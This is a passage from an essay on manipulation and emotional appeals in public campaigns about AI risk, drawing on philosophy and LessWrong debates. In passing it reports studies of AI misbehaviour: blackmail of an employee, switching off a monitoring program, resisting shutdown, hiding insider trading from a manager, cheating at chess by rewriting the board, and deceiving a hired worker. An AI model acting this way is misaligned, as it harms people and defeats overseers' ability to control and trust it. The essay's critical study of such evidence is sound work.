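The phrase about rules of thumb could also be too broad, since it could count a chatbot as manipulative for truthfully telling a patient what most heart specialists recommend. The definition needs to distinguish relying on a good rule from exploiting a bad one, or exploiting a good one where it doesn't apply.

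A researcher also has to decide whether to measure what the AI does or how it affects people. An AI could use manipulative tactics in every message and persuade nobody, so counting its tactics would be a poor way to measure how much it changes people's minds.

The word "deliberately" causes a different problem. Marcia Baron, who has written about manipulative people, notes that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating somebody without having realised it. With software, unintended manipulation may be the normal case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones get more people to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Samin's chatbot, with its invented survey figure, may be a smaller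 example.

We could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that machines only do something like it. Alternatively, on Klenk's account, we could blame designers who took no care over how their system would influence people, even if they never planned to manipulate anyone.

Noggle once proposed using the speaker's standards to judge individuals and objective standards to decide public policy. Werner objects that the word "manipulation" would then have two uses with no clear connection between them. But for testing AI, objective standards seem the better choice. Noggle advises people who worry about manipulating others to look into their own hearts. A researcher can't do that for a chatbot, but she can check whether its claims are true and whether the people who talked to it ended up misinformed.

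### Is manipulation always wrong?

Whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions, though people easily confuse them because "manipulative" is usually an accusation. If we defined manipulation as wrongful influence, it would always be wrong, but Allen Wood objects that the word would then no longer explain anything. If someone asks what is wrong with a social media site, "it manipulates people" ought to be an informative answer. Under that definition, it would mean only that the site influences people wrongly.

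Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, can get her to say where it is by manipulating her. Very few people would want him to hold back.

On a more moderate view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Irving would be right to manipulate Tonya to find the bomb, but it would be better to find it without manipulating her. The same might be true of someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Even though the decision was hers, it still seems that he should have looked for another way to help her keep to it.

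A weaker view is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that some situations remove the presumption altogether. A playwright who works on the audience's emotions does nothing wrong, and neither does a footballer who feints left and runs right. Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation isn't wrong at all and that the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it.

Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as putting an insecure guest at ease by something other than reasons. So his disagreement with the others is partly about what to call manipulation. If we use the word as broadly as he does, we learn very little about whether an act is wrong from hearing that it is manipulative.

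On either moderate view, derekz's show could be manipulative and still justified. It could also be wrong without being manipulative, for example if the robot was likely to injure someone in the front row.

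## Where does an emotional appeal that contains no lie belong?

The photograph on the cigarette packet and derekz's robot show could both frighten people without containing a lie, yet most of us would object more readily to the show. The difference depends partly on how well the fear matches the danger, and partly on how people came to be afraid and what they believe afterwards.

### When fear is no mistake

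In the *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle complains that stirring up a jury's anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler just before using it. Later in the same work, he explains how to arouse these and other emotions, which he describes as feelings that change people's judgments.

The two passages are easier to reconcile if emotions depend partly on beliefs. Aristotle defines fear as pain or disturbance at the thought of some destructive or painful harm to come. He adds that the harm has to seem close, since everyone knows they will die but few people worry about it while death is far off. A speaker who wants to frighten an audience therefore has to convince them that they are in danger, perhaps by pointing to people like them who have already suffered, and the audience can ask whether the danger is real.

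In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish two ways an emotion can fail to fit its object. It can have the wrong shape, as when someone fears a spider that can't hurt them, or the wrong size, as when someone is terrified of a wasp, which is dangerous enough to warrant only a little fear. They warn against confusing whether an emotion fits with whether it is good to have. A climber halfway up a cliff might be safer without fear, but her fear would still fit the drop below her. Conversely, a health campaign might do some good by making people terrified of a mild illness, but their terror wouldn't fit.

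Fear in proportion to a real danger is not a mistake, so someone who causes it by describing the danger truthfully has not misled anyone. Noggle's speaker who describes starving children does much the same with sadness.

Proportion is hard to judge when people disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everybody may find dread fitting, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will find it absurd. We can't say who is right about the dread without first settling how dangerous AI is. The political theorist Keith Dowding, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a standard that doesn't require this. In an ideal democratic debate, nobody would appeal to reasons they don't accept or to emotions they don't share.

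Requiring speakers to feel the emotions they evoke would rule out a campaigner who is privately calm about AI but terrifies other people to raise money. The requirement seems too strict in other cases, though. A firefighter who is no longer afraid of fires does nothing wrong by making schoolchildren afraid of them, as long as he thinks they should be afraid.

An emotion can also fit the facts by luck. Suppose AI is as dangerous as Roko believed, and the audience leaves the robot show with the right amount of fear. The fake blood would have frightened them just as much if AI had been harmless. Renzo's account of manipulation covers cases like this, because it includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. So we also need to ask what the fear depends on.

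### Taking someone's word for it

If a patient takes a pill on her doctor's advice but cannot follow the argument for taking it, is she responding to a reason?

Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that most nudges give people reasons, often by hinting at a recommendation, rather than bypassing reason as critics say. A surgeon who mentions the patients who survive, and not those who die, may be hinting that he favours operating, and it is sensible to give weight to a surgeon's opinion.

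In one of Levy's examples, researchers asked lung specialists whether they would order a CT scan for a patient, and 54 per cent said yes. They told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan but that it hadn't yet taken place, and 71 per cent of these let it go ahead. The researchers called the difference a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the symptoms call for. That is a good reply, although some of the specialists may not have wanted to bother cancelling.

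*Nudges in a post-truth world* argues that people probably evolved to weigh what they hear by who says it because this helped them to reason well. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives trust in a credible speaker as a counterexample to the idea that manipulation means bypassing conscious thought, and makes a similar point about rules of thumb. For example, if someone asks you which of two foreign cities is larger, you can do quite well by picking the one you have heard of, because people talk about large cities more.

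Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, objects that taking something to be a recommendation is not the same as recognising one. He imagines a woman who, whenever she finds a shop receipt on the pavement, assumes that somebody dropped it to recommend the shop. She might occasionally be right, but she would have assumed the same if she were wrong.

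People may respond to many nudges in the same way. In one experiment that made certain foods easier to notice, only 3 of 91 people could afterwards say correctly what the researchers had done. Telling people the purpose of the nudge did not change how well it worked. They seem to have responded to the position of the food itself. If they had been treating it as advice, we might expect them to care whether anyone had meant it as advice.

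Douglas also argues that the most plausible version of Levy's defence excuses too much. Suppose prisoners aren't drinking enough water, so the canteen staff spray a hormone into the air to make them thirsty. The prisoners have a reason to drink, and their thirst is a natural process that usually tracks that reason. But nobody would say the staff had reasoned with them.

The objection is strong against shelves and sprays but weaker against speakers. A patient who learned that a drug company was paying her doctor would usually trust the doctor less, so her trust depends to some extent on whether the doctor deserves it. Similarly, the smoker would probably be somewhat less afraid if he learned that the photograph showed a healthy lung painted black. But a prisoner who learns about the spray is still thirsty. A gory show may be partly like the spray, since people who know that a horror film is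 made up can still be afraid when they get home.

Even a sound rule of thumb can serve a dishonest speaker. An advertiser who puts an actor in a white coat relies on the good rule that doctors know about medicine, in a case where it doesn't apply. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) accepts that people can reason well when nudged, but worries that designers can rely on this to guide people towards the designers' own ends. Levy (2017), answering an earlier critic in *Nudges to reason*, concedes that such nudges may threaten people's autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances.

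### One clip out of a hundred

An appeal can seem to pass both of these tests and still mislead. Suppose a campaigner shows the public a genuine film of an AI system doing something alarming, such as switching off the program that monitors it, and says only true things about the film. Viewers become afraid because of what the system did, and they would calm down if they came to believe the film was fake.

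Whether the fear is well founded depends on how she chose the film. Suppose a dangerous system would do this in 30 per cent of runs and a safe one in 3 per cent. If she ran the system once, having decided beforehand to publish whatever happened, then the film is ten times as likely if the system is dangerous. Now suppose she ran it 100 times and published one alarming run. The viewers are really learning only that at least one of the runs was alarming:

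| Number of runs | Chance of an alarming run if dangerous | Chance if safe | How strongly the film favours danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 to 1 |

With 100 runs, she could almost certainly have made the same film about a safe system. A viewer who initially thought the system had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and who assumes there was only one run, will now raise that to about 53 per cent. If he knew that she had picked the film from 100 runs, he should raise it only to about 10.4 per cent.

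The other 99 runs contain the information he needs. If the system did the alarming thing in 30 of the 100 runs, that is overwhelming evidence of danger. If it did it in only 3, the evidence favours safety by tens of billions to one, provided the runs are independent and these are the only two possibilities. The campaigner could show the same film in either case.

People can select like this without meaning to deceive anyone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But her trainers hadn't worked out how often she would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance. When Herb Terrace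 recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

Leaving out the circumstances can have a similar effect. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, and had deceived the worker by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that people who repeat this story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and that the researcher did the browsing because the model couldn't. Someone who hears the short version will probably imagine that the machine planned and did all this alone.

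Staging can also weaken the evidence. Suppose researchers design a situation in which a dangerous system would misbehave in 95 per cent of runs and a safe one in 80 per cent. Misbehaviour in a single run is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. An audience that doesn't know about the staging will draw far too strong a conclusion, even if the researchers report every run.

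### Four demonstrations

Imagine four ways to show the public that AI might escape human control:

1. A campaigner gives an AI system ordinary office work, and it switches off its monitoring program. She publishes the film with the instructions she gave, and says how many times she ran it and how often this happened.
2. She tells the system to achieve its goal at all costs and lets it discover that the monitoring program will stop it. It switches the program off, and she explains all this to the audience.
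3. She sets up the same situation but shows only the film.
4. She puts on derekz's stage show, with a robot, an actor and fake blood.

None of them needs to include a lie. This is how three of the accounts of manipulation would classify them:

| Demonstration | Trickery, by the speaker's standards | Hidden influence | Not caring about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, explained | No, if she thinks the fear fits | No | No, if she chose it because it is good evidence |
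| Contrived run, explained | No, if she thinks people will understand what the conditions mean | No | No, if she chose it to show what the system can do |
| Contrived run, unexplained | Yes, if she expects people to take it for an ordinary run | Yes, if people can't easily find out how it came about | Yes, if she left out the conditions to make it more frightening |
| Acted gore | Yes, if she wants people to think the robot is choosing, or to be more afraid than she thinks they should be | Only if people can't tell that it is acted | Yes, if she chose gore just because it shocks |

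The accounts mostly agree about the film that leaves out the conditions, at least when the campaigner knows what she is doing. If she sincerely thinks the conditions are a boring detail, she isn't tricking anybody by her own standards, though Klenk might still blame her for taking no care over whether the film gave people a reason to be afraid. The audience is misled either way, so here it seems better to judge the film by what it leads people to believe than by what she was thinking.

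The accounts can also disagree about ordinary emotional appeals. Suppose a public relations firm shows an honest film with all the figures, but only because its tests found that this film raised the most money. The firm is like Gorin's politician, who gave good arguments only to win votes. Klenk's account counts this as manipulation, but the trickery account doesn't, provided the firm thinks the fear is appropriate. Klenk would have a point about the firm, but a viewer who becomes worried after seeing the figures hasn't made a mistake.

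The accounts differ most over the stage show when everybody knows it is theatre. It isn't hidden, and the audience needn't form any false belief about the robot. But Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In his example, an estate agent bakes biscuits to make a house smell homely, and buyers may know why she did it and still find themselves wanting the house. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, the audience would be partly responsible for stopping it by noticing, when that responsibility should fall on the person doing it.

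The fake blood resembles the biscuits, because it could make people more afraid of AI without telling them anything about AI. The show passes Noggle's test if the organisers think the public isn't afraid enough, but it fails Renzo's if it makes people act on a reason that has nothing to do with the danger. A play can also contain an argument. A character might explain why a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, and the audience could think about that afterwards. derekz's version, in which the robot nails a man to a cross, contains no such argument.

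### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of tests called *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known test, researchers gave an AI model a goal and the role of an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from an email that an employee who might get in its way was having an affair, and it blackmailed the employee.

Summerfield and colleagues object that Anthropic's researchers wrote the story in a way that encouraged blackmail. It ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the researchers admitted in their supplementary material. So the test shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is relatively weak evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

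They also object more broadly that much of the alarm over such tests comes from the frightening stories in them and not from what the model does. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and then shut itself down, and it sometimes fails to shut down. If the researchers had instead told it to recommend one dessert and also said that another was better, it might waver in the same way, but nobody would think this threatened humanity.

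That is a useful warning, but the story can be relevant. A loose wire is dangerous if it sometimes makes a lift ignore its stop button, but not if it only affects the music. Similarly, a model's wavering over conflicting instructions could matter a great deal when one of them is to stop.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how they will behave at home. This comparison is reassuring only if the model stops playing the part when the situation is real. An actor who robs someone on stage gives the wallet back afterwards, but an AI system with access to a company's email could send a real threat while "playing" a blackmailer. The comparison would be much more reassuring if researchers showed that models behave differently when they have good reason to think real people will suffer.

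The best defence of contrived tests is that a single counterexample can refute some claims. In a similar study, a model managing an invented share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said they were offering an "existence proof", not estimating how likely such behaviour was in practice. One genuine case of blackmail would refute the claim that no AI system would ever blackmail anybody unless a person told it to, even if researchers had to run the test a hundred times to find it, but it would be poor evidence that AI systems often blackmail people.

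Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. Their discussion of a study in which models played chess against a strong program shows how much this can help. They accept that o3 often cheated, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, but the figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8 per cent. The study also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, when they could simply have been bad moves.

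Their paper appeared a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. That attack is better evidence than the blackmail test that AI systems can do serious harm outside a fictional scenario, but like the test, a single incident doesn't show how often such harm will happen.

Anthropic's test belongs with the contrived run that the campaigner explains, but the explanation can easily get lost. A researcher might put the conditions in a supplement, a journalist might leave them out, and a campaigner might then tell an audience that an AI blackmailed someone to get its way. The story is then like the film shown without its conditions, even if everyone who passed it on said only true things. Summerfield and colleagues note that the press often reports such research with references to Skynet. Someone who retells the story can prevent most of the damage by adding that researchers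 built a fictional situation in which blackmail was the obvious way to succeed.

### A message for people who aren't experts

A campaigner can make an emotional appeal without showing people anything. In 2024 a LessWrong member proposed a message for people who pay little attention to politics or AI. The message is that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, and that you don't have to be an expert to find this scary. If the best experts still disagree, and the possible mistakes are an unnecessary delay and human extinction, it is reasonable to want the companies to stop until someone works out what is going on.

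The message appeals to fear and asks listeners to rely on experts, but it is also an argument. Suppose extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a delay would certainly prevent extinction, it is the better choice when the chance of extinction without it is above about 1 in 1,000. If a delay would remove only a tenth of the risk, the chance must be above about 1 in 100. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is above both. A listener who disagrees can say which step is wrong. For instance, a delay might do more harm than the message implies if it holds up new medicines, or might not help at all if other countries carry on.

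So the message is much closer to rational persuasion than to the dark arts. Its proposer thought only a very wide definition would count it as dark arts, which seems right. People who can't judge the technical arguments have to rely mostly on what experts think, and disagreement among experts is a sensible reason for caution when one of the possible mistakes is permanent.

A speaker could still misuse "experts disagree". It is true of almost any subject on which a few experts dissent, so a campaigner against vaccines could say it too. It gives the listener a good reason only if the disagreement is substantial, so a fair version would say roughly how many experts are worried and how worried they are. Campaigners may be tempted to leave this out, because the 5 per cent figure did badly when AI Impacts tested it. "The experts can't agree" might well frighten more people, but someone who chose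 it for that reason would be hiding the number the listener most needs.

The proposer also wanted speakers to end by saying that the underlying danger would remain even if a minor detail was wrong. That is fair if the detail really is minor, but speakers who say it about everything teach their listeners to ignore corrections.

A commenter doubted that the message would work. In the commenter's less technical circles, many people saw AI as a way of stealing from artists and dismissed any suggestion that the technology itself was powerful as hype. They would stop listening at the first hint of AI smarter than humans. The commenter also vaguely felt that anyone using the dark arts should "go big or go home", but couldn't say what this would mean in practice.

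The proposer replied that the message was for people who hadn't yet formed these views, and the commenter admitted losing track of that. But the commenter had also worried that these people might confuse the warning about extinction with more familiar complaints about art theft or bias, perhaps with encouragement from opponents. This worry has some support from the volunteer who found that almost everybody he leafleted already disliked AI, mostly for reasons other than extinction.

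Neither the proposer nor the commenter had tested the message. The proposer suspected that many people don't vote because they feel too ignorant to choose, and that they might welcome an argument that treats not knowing as a virtue, but wanted someone to find out. If the commenter's worry is right, a woman might hear the message, think of an illustrator she knows who has lost work, and sign the petition. Nobody has tricked her, but a campaigner who notices what she is thinking of and takes her signature without saying anything has won her support before giving her the reason.

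## When is persuasion without reasoning permissible?

A campaigner who sees a woman sign a petition for the wrong reason could explain the petition to her again. But the campaigner might think that the petition is right, that the woman will never follow the argument, and that someone else will change the woman's mind about something later that day. Nesov defended persuasion without reasoning along these lines in 2009.

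### Closer to the truth

In *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, Nesov worried that people who can't judge arguments can be persuaded of many wrong things. If a campaigner with a true claim leaves them alone, they believe whoever reaches them next instead of reasoning for themselves. Nesov concluded that anything that brings them closer to the truth is good to do in their situation, given how many of the things people habitually do to them are bad.

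The excuse for persuading without reasoning is stronger in Nesov's case than in the surgeon's. The surgeon couldn't avoid influencing his patient but, like the man on the crowded train, he wanted to do on purpose what would otherwise happen by accident. In Nesov's case, other people are deliberately pushing the listener the wrong way. If someone is shoving a passenger towards the edge of a platform, you may push the passenger back without first asking his opinion.

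Only someone who already knows the truth can apply Nesov's test, and even then it can be unclear whether a belief has moved closer to the truth. Suppose the real chance that AI will destroy humanity is 5 per cent, and a man raises his estimate from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent after seeing the robot show. He was about 5 percentage points too low and is now 45 too high, so his error has grown. Measured in odds, however, it has shrunk, because he was about 53 times too low and is now 19 times too high.

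People can also get closer to the truth on one question and further from it on another. A commenter in the 2009 thread suggested writing realistic fiction about a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips and destroys everything else in the process. Readers might learn that a very intelligent machine needn't share human values. Another member objected that such an AI would never go to war with a friendly one, because both would predict the winner and settle. The first commenter agreed that the two AIs were very unlikely to be evenly matched, and that humans couldn't follow the battle if they were, but thought a good story justified getting both details wrong. That seems reasonable for a novel, but less so for a public information film, whose viewers expect the details to be true.

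### When the stakes are high

If an FBI interrogator may manipulate Tonya to find her bomb, a gory stage show might seem justified too, since AI could kill everyone.

But the two cases differ in several ways. The interrogator knows there is a bomb, and the police can deal with it once he learns where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Tonya's own evil intentions may also help justify what he does to her. The audience at the robot show hasn't hidden anything. Even the interrogator should prefer an honest method if he has one that works, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that campaigners often have one.

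High stakes make it more important to decide correctly whether to put on a show, but they don't justify it on their own. Nobody can estimate well enough whether the show is more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it. If it had one chance in a million of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and by that reckoning almost any trick would be justified. But if it also had two chances in a million of causing extinction, perhaps by persuading a general that he needs killer robots before his rivals get them, it would cause a net loss of 8,000 lives on average.

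One commenter in the thread pointed out that both developing AI and holding it back could risk extinction. If people refused to develop AI until someone could prove it was safe, they might be less able to cope with some other threat to humanity. That argument may be wrong, but a campaigner who relies on fear is unlikely to find out, because frightened audiences don't usually respond with estimates of the risks.

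Soares dislikes a related argument from the stakes, that people should pay attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny. In a reply to a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, his essay urging people to state their real views, he says that campaigners do a lot of damage when they argue this way. He doesn't think the chance is tiny, and he would rather they said that the race to build superhuman AI is "ridiculously risky", a claim that a sceptic can at least dispute.

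### A film can work for either side

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes the best-known case against relying on persuasion without reasoning. Alexander was responding to the journalist Tim Harford, who feared that facts could not overcome the tobacco industry's methods and hoped that engaging documentaries might help. Alexander pointed out that health officials could make a moving film about a smoker who died of lung cancer, but a tobacco company could make its own moving film, perhaps about someone who gets cancer from asbestos and is saved by research the company funded.

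Alexander calls documentaries, rhetoric and violence symmetric weapons. He thinks that argument, under good conditions, works better for people who are right. Here are some invented figures:

| Method | Convinces people when the claim is true | Convinces people when it is false | Odds that the claim is true, for someone who started at even odds and was convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 30% | 30% | 1 to 1 |
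| Argument | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |

Suppose a woman comes across 100 true claims and 100 false ones. If she sees a film about each, she ends up believing 30 true claims and 30 false ones, so being convinced by a film is no evidence that its claim is true. If she hears an argument for each instead, she believes 30 true claims and 10 false ones, so three-quarters of her new beliefs are correct. The arguments also make her doubts slightly informative. They leave her unconvinced of 70 true claims and 90 false ones, so a claim she doubts has a 44 per cent chance of being true, compared with 50 per cent after the films.

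The figures for argument depend on the assumption that something stops people from arguing well for false claims, but the lying chatbots showed that this isn't always true. Argument favours the truth only if speakers are honest or listeners can check what they say. Alexander acknowledges that the ideal conditions may never occur in real life.

An honest film-maker could reply that she chooses which claims to film by investigating them first. Suppose nine in ten of the claims she films are true. Someone who believes all her films will then be right nine times in ten, more often than the woman in the example was with argument.

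This reply is good but incomplete, because her rivals believe the same about themselves. If she makes a film saying that AI is dangerous and an equally confident rival makes one saying that it isn't, one of them is wrong, so between them they are right half the time. A viewer can do better only by finding out which of them checks her claims properly, perhaps by looking at whether the claims in her earlier films turned out to be true. He is then relying on a reason to trust her and not on the film.

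Alexander says people should use symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, if only because their opponents will. But he says those who rely on them can only "win by coincidence", and he expects each side to win about equally often over time. AI campaigners may win less often, since the companies that build AI can afford many more film-makers.

His own remedy is for people to sit down with someone they disagree with and expect to shift each other's views only a little. This is slow, and someone who thinks AI could kill everybody within five years may not have time for it. But a shocking film is a poor substitute if the public has to stay interested for all five years. A campaigner can also combine the two, using a film to get people's attention and an argument to convince them. The film would still be symmetric, but it would help bring an audience to an asymmetric argument.

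Alexander also describes a method that might produce a better film. Two research teams had reached opposite conclusions about whether correcting people's mistakes makes them believe the mistakes more firmly. The teams designed a larger study together, checked each other's work and jointly published the result, which was that corrections mostly didn't have this effect. A campaigner and a sceptic could make a film about AI in the same way, keeping only the scenes that both considered fair. The film would probably be less frightening, but neither of them could have shaped it to support whatever conclusion they liked.

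### Deciding that someone can't use reasons

Some people would object to the robot show even if they knew that AI was dangerous, because the organisers would have decided that certain people weren't worth reasoning with and would be operating them like machines.

This objection owes a lot to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. He had a low opinion of oratory, which he thought exploited people's weaknesses even in a good cause. Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as levers and uses a bad reason if it moves the listener further than a good one.

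A strict Kantian might rule out too much. If respect meant treating everybody as a purely intellectual being, we could never appeal to anyone's feelings, even when fear or sadness is fitting. Renzo avoids this problem by objecting only when a manipulator makes a person's reasoning serve the manipulator's purposes. Renzo says this happens even when the manipulator wants her to get what she wants, because the manipulator has taken it upon himself to decide whether and how she pursues it.

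Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has little to do with autonomy, because a manipulated person still makes a choice and a perfectly autonomous person wouldn't necessarily refuse to be manipulated. Her main example is courtship, in which people hide their faults and try to be fascinating. Most of us would not want to replace this with an exchange of evidence. She has a point about courtship, but two people on a date both know roughly what is going on and do it to each other. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, which would explain why the same behaviour may be fine on a date and wrong in a campaign that claims to inform the public.

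Someone could also defend Roko by saying that he was right about some people. If a toddler is about to run into the road, you shout instead of explaining stopping distances. But a toddler can't use the explanation in time, whereas the adults Roko had in mind may only have needed to hear the reasons in a form they could follow, as some believers in conspiracy theories did.

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* also asks how people who think facts and logic don't work on half the population know they aren't in that half. If they used facts and logic to find out, they have already assumed that facts and logic work on them. Alexander thinks other people have as much difficulty with the truth as we do. He says it took us years and hundreds of books to reach our own opinions, so we shouldn't give up on others after a five-minute shouting match.

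Concern about manipulation can be disrespectful too. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of calling certain sales methods manipulative because they couldn't believe that sensible people would buy the products. Similarly, an AI company might dismiss worried voters as people who have watched too many films, even though some of them may have read more about AI than the company's spokesman has.

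### Could the organisers tell the audience?

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok proposed that anyone tempted to lie should ask whether they could defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including the ones they mean to deceive. We can ask the same about persuasion that contains no lie.

A health department could print under its photograph of a diseased lung, "We chose this picture because we want you to be afraid of smoking. Here is how many smokers die of it." The caption would annoy some smokers, but it would reveal nothing the department needed to hide. If the organisers of the robot show were equally open, they would have to tell their audience, "We have shown you this because we don't think you could follow the argument. We're also counting on you not to look us up." That would give the audience a good reason to ignore the show.

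Relying on people not to check is the hardest part to defend. A shopkeeper who sells faulty kettles only to customers who look too shy to return them may not have told a lie. But his plan depends on them not returning the kettles, and he would have to stop if they found out about it. Roko did state his view on a public website, but that isn't the same as being willing to say it to the people it was about.

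Whether a method of persuasion would still work if people knew about it is a separate question from whether they could reasonably accept it. Bok's test concerns the second question. Janice's father could announce that he was trying to make her feel guilty, and she might cancel her trip anyway, but she could reasonably object to his method. A chatbot's persuasion may still work after a warning, but that doesn't make a bad method acceptable.

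The test has exceptions. If you compliment a nervous guest to put him at ease, telling him why would spoil the effect, though he would probably forgive you if he found out. You could also defend the general practice, even to nervous guests. It's much harder to imagine anyone agreeing to a practice of frightening people who are unlikely to check what they're told.

### What happens when alarm pays

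In a December 2024 LessWrong discussion of AI demonstrations, a commenter raised a problem that appears only when many people try to persuade this way. If campaigners can gain political power by warning of a crisis without evidence, anyone can do the same with any risk they choose, and nothing in the system favours true warnings.

Suppose ten groups a year warn of a catastrophe and one of them is right. If frightening films raise money whether or not the danger is real, another ninety groups may start making them. Then only one warning in a hundred would be true, and the public would be sensible to ignore them all. A commenter on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* complained in 2009 that the typical person already hears constantly about new dangers, from swine flu to tiny self-copying machines that eat the planet, and can't possibly tell how likely each of them is.

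Steven Byrnes, who had started the 2024 discussion, replied that evidence doesn't have to be a demonstration. Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two founders of computer science, worried about intelligent machines long before anyone could build one, and Byrnes thought they had reasoned soundly. Ideally, he said, everyone would examine such arguments and worry about the right things. The commenter answered that this can't happen because most people can't check a complicated argument outside their own field, and that this won't change because society gains so much from having specialists.

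Both of them seem to be right. If we worried only about dangers we had already seen, we would hear about some too late. But a campaigner who can't demonstrate a danger can still publish the argument that it exists, so that specialists can look for mistakes and everyone else can see whether they find any. The gory show gives specialists nothing to check. The commenter's objection also applies to people who profit from reassurance. A company that tells the public its AI is safe without saying how it knows is asking for the same kind of reward.

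### Losing the people who check

jimmy's worry about "nut jobs" in 2009 was part of a trade. How much dark art to use, he thought, depends on how much you value the attention of people who aren't being rational about the subject. Another member had seen this happen with science fiction. Once a film has made a danger famous, anyone who mentions the real version sounds like a fan who has confused the two.

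Whether the trade is worth making depends on who needs convincing. A third member thought that only the few thousand people who worked on AI had to take the danger seriously. If so, a show that impressed a million viewers but embarrassed a few hundred researchers would be a disaster. If voters have to be convinced first, because politicians answer to them, the show might be worth it. But the campaigner will still need researchers later, when the politicians ask them whether any of it is true.

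Careful listeners stop listening to the show, and they also give less weight to whatever its organisers say afterwards. Suppose a scientist thinks that a campaigner would warn of danger in 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. A warning from him multiplies her odds that a system is dangerous by nine. Then she learns that he exaggerates when it suits him, and decides that he would warn of danger in 60 per cent of safe systems. His next warning multiplies her odds by only 1.5, even if he is being scrupulous this time.

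A LessWrong member who had studied marketing, propaganda and cults once said they trusted Roko's unguarded comments more than anything they might hear from the Singularity Institute's chosen representatives, because a sane person can trust a salesman only so far. The representatives may have been entirely honest, but they lost some credibility because this listener knew that people with a cause sometimes lie for it.

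A campaigner might try to keep the show from careful listeners by putting it on for one audience and giving the researchers a paper. That would work only until someone from either audience told the other what they had seen or read.

These objections still allow a fair amount of persuasion without argument. A campaigner can use a frightening film if she has good reason to think the fear is warranted, presents the case for that fear where people can examine it, and would be willing to tell viewers why she chose the film. She can also shout in a real emergency. She can't easily defend the plan from 2009, in which the show replaces the argument because the audience supposedly can't use one.

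### How campaigners have gone about it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could explain the danger from AI to the public without badly distorting it. He thought the case for mass outreach rested on hoping that a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" would happen to make people cautious and so gain a few years. He guessed that this would do more harm than good. He acknowledged that others disagreed, but thought that anyone who expected a better result was relying on unrealistic assumptions.

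If Shah is right about what people would believe, a successful campaign would fail Nesov's test on nearly everything except its conclusion. But his prediction seems too pessimistic if campaigners start from concerns people already have good reason to hold. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary concerns about job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance are connected to the larger fear of humans gradually losing control. Someone who objects to a company replacing her colleagues with software that nobody can question is already right about part of the argument, and a campaigner can truthfully tell her the rest.

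Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture and campaign for limits on AI, are more optimistic. They argued in an interview that campaigners can do remarkably well by telling politicians, their advisers and ordinary people exactly what they think and trusting them to understand it, since politicians don't want to die either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) similarly says it is blunt because audiences are tired of political performance and know when someone is manipulating them.

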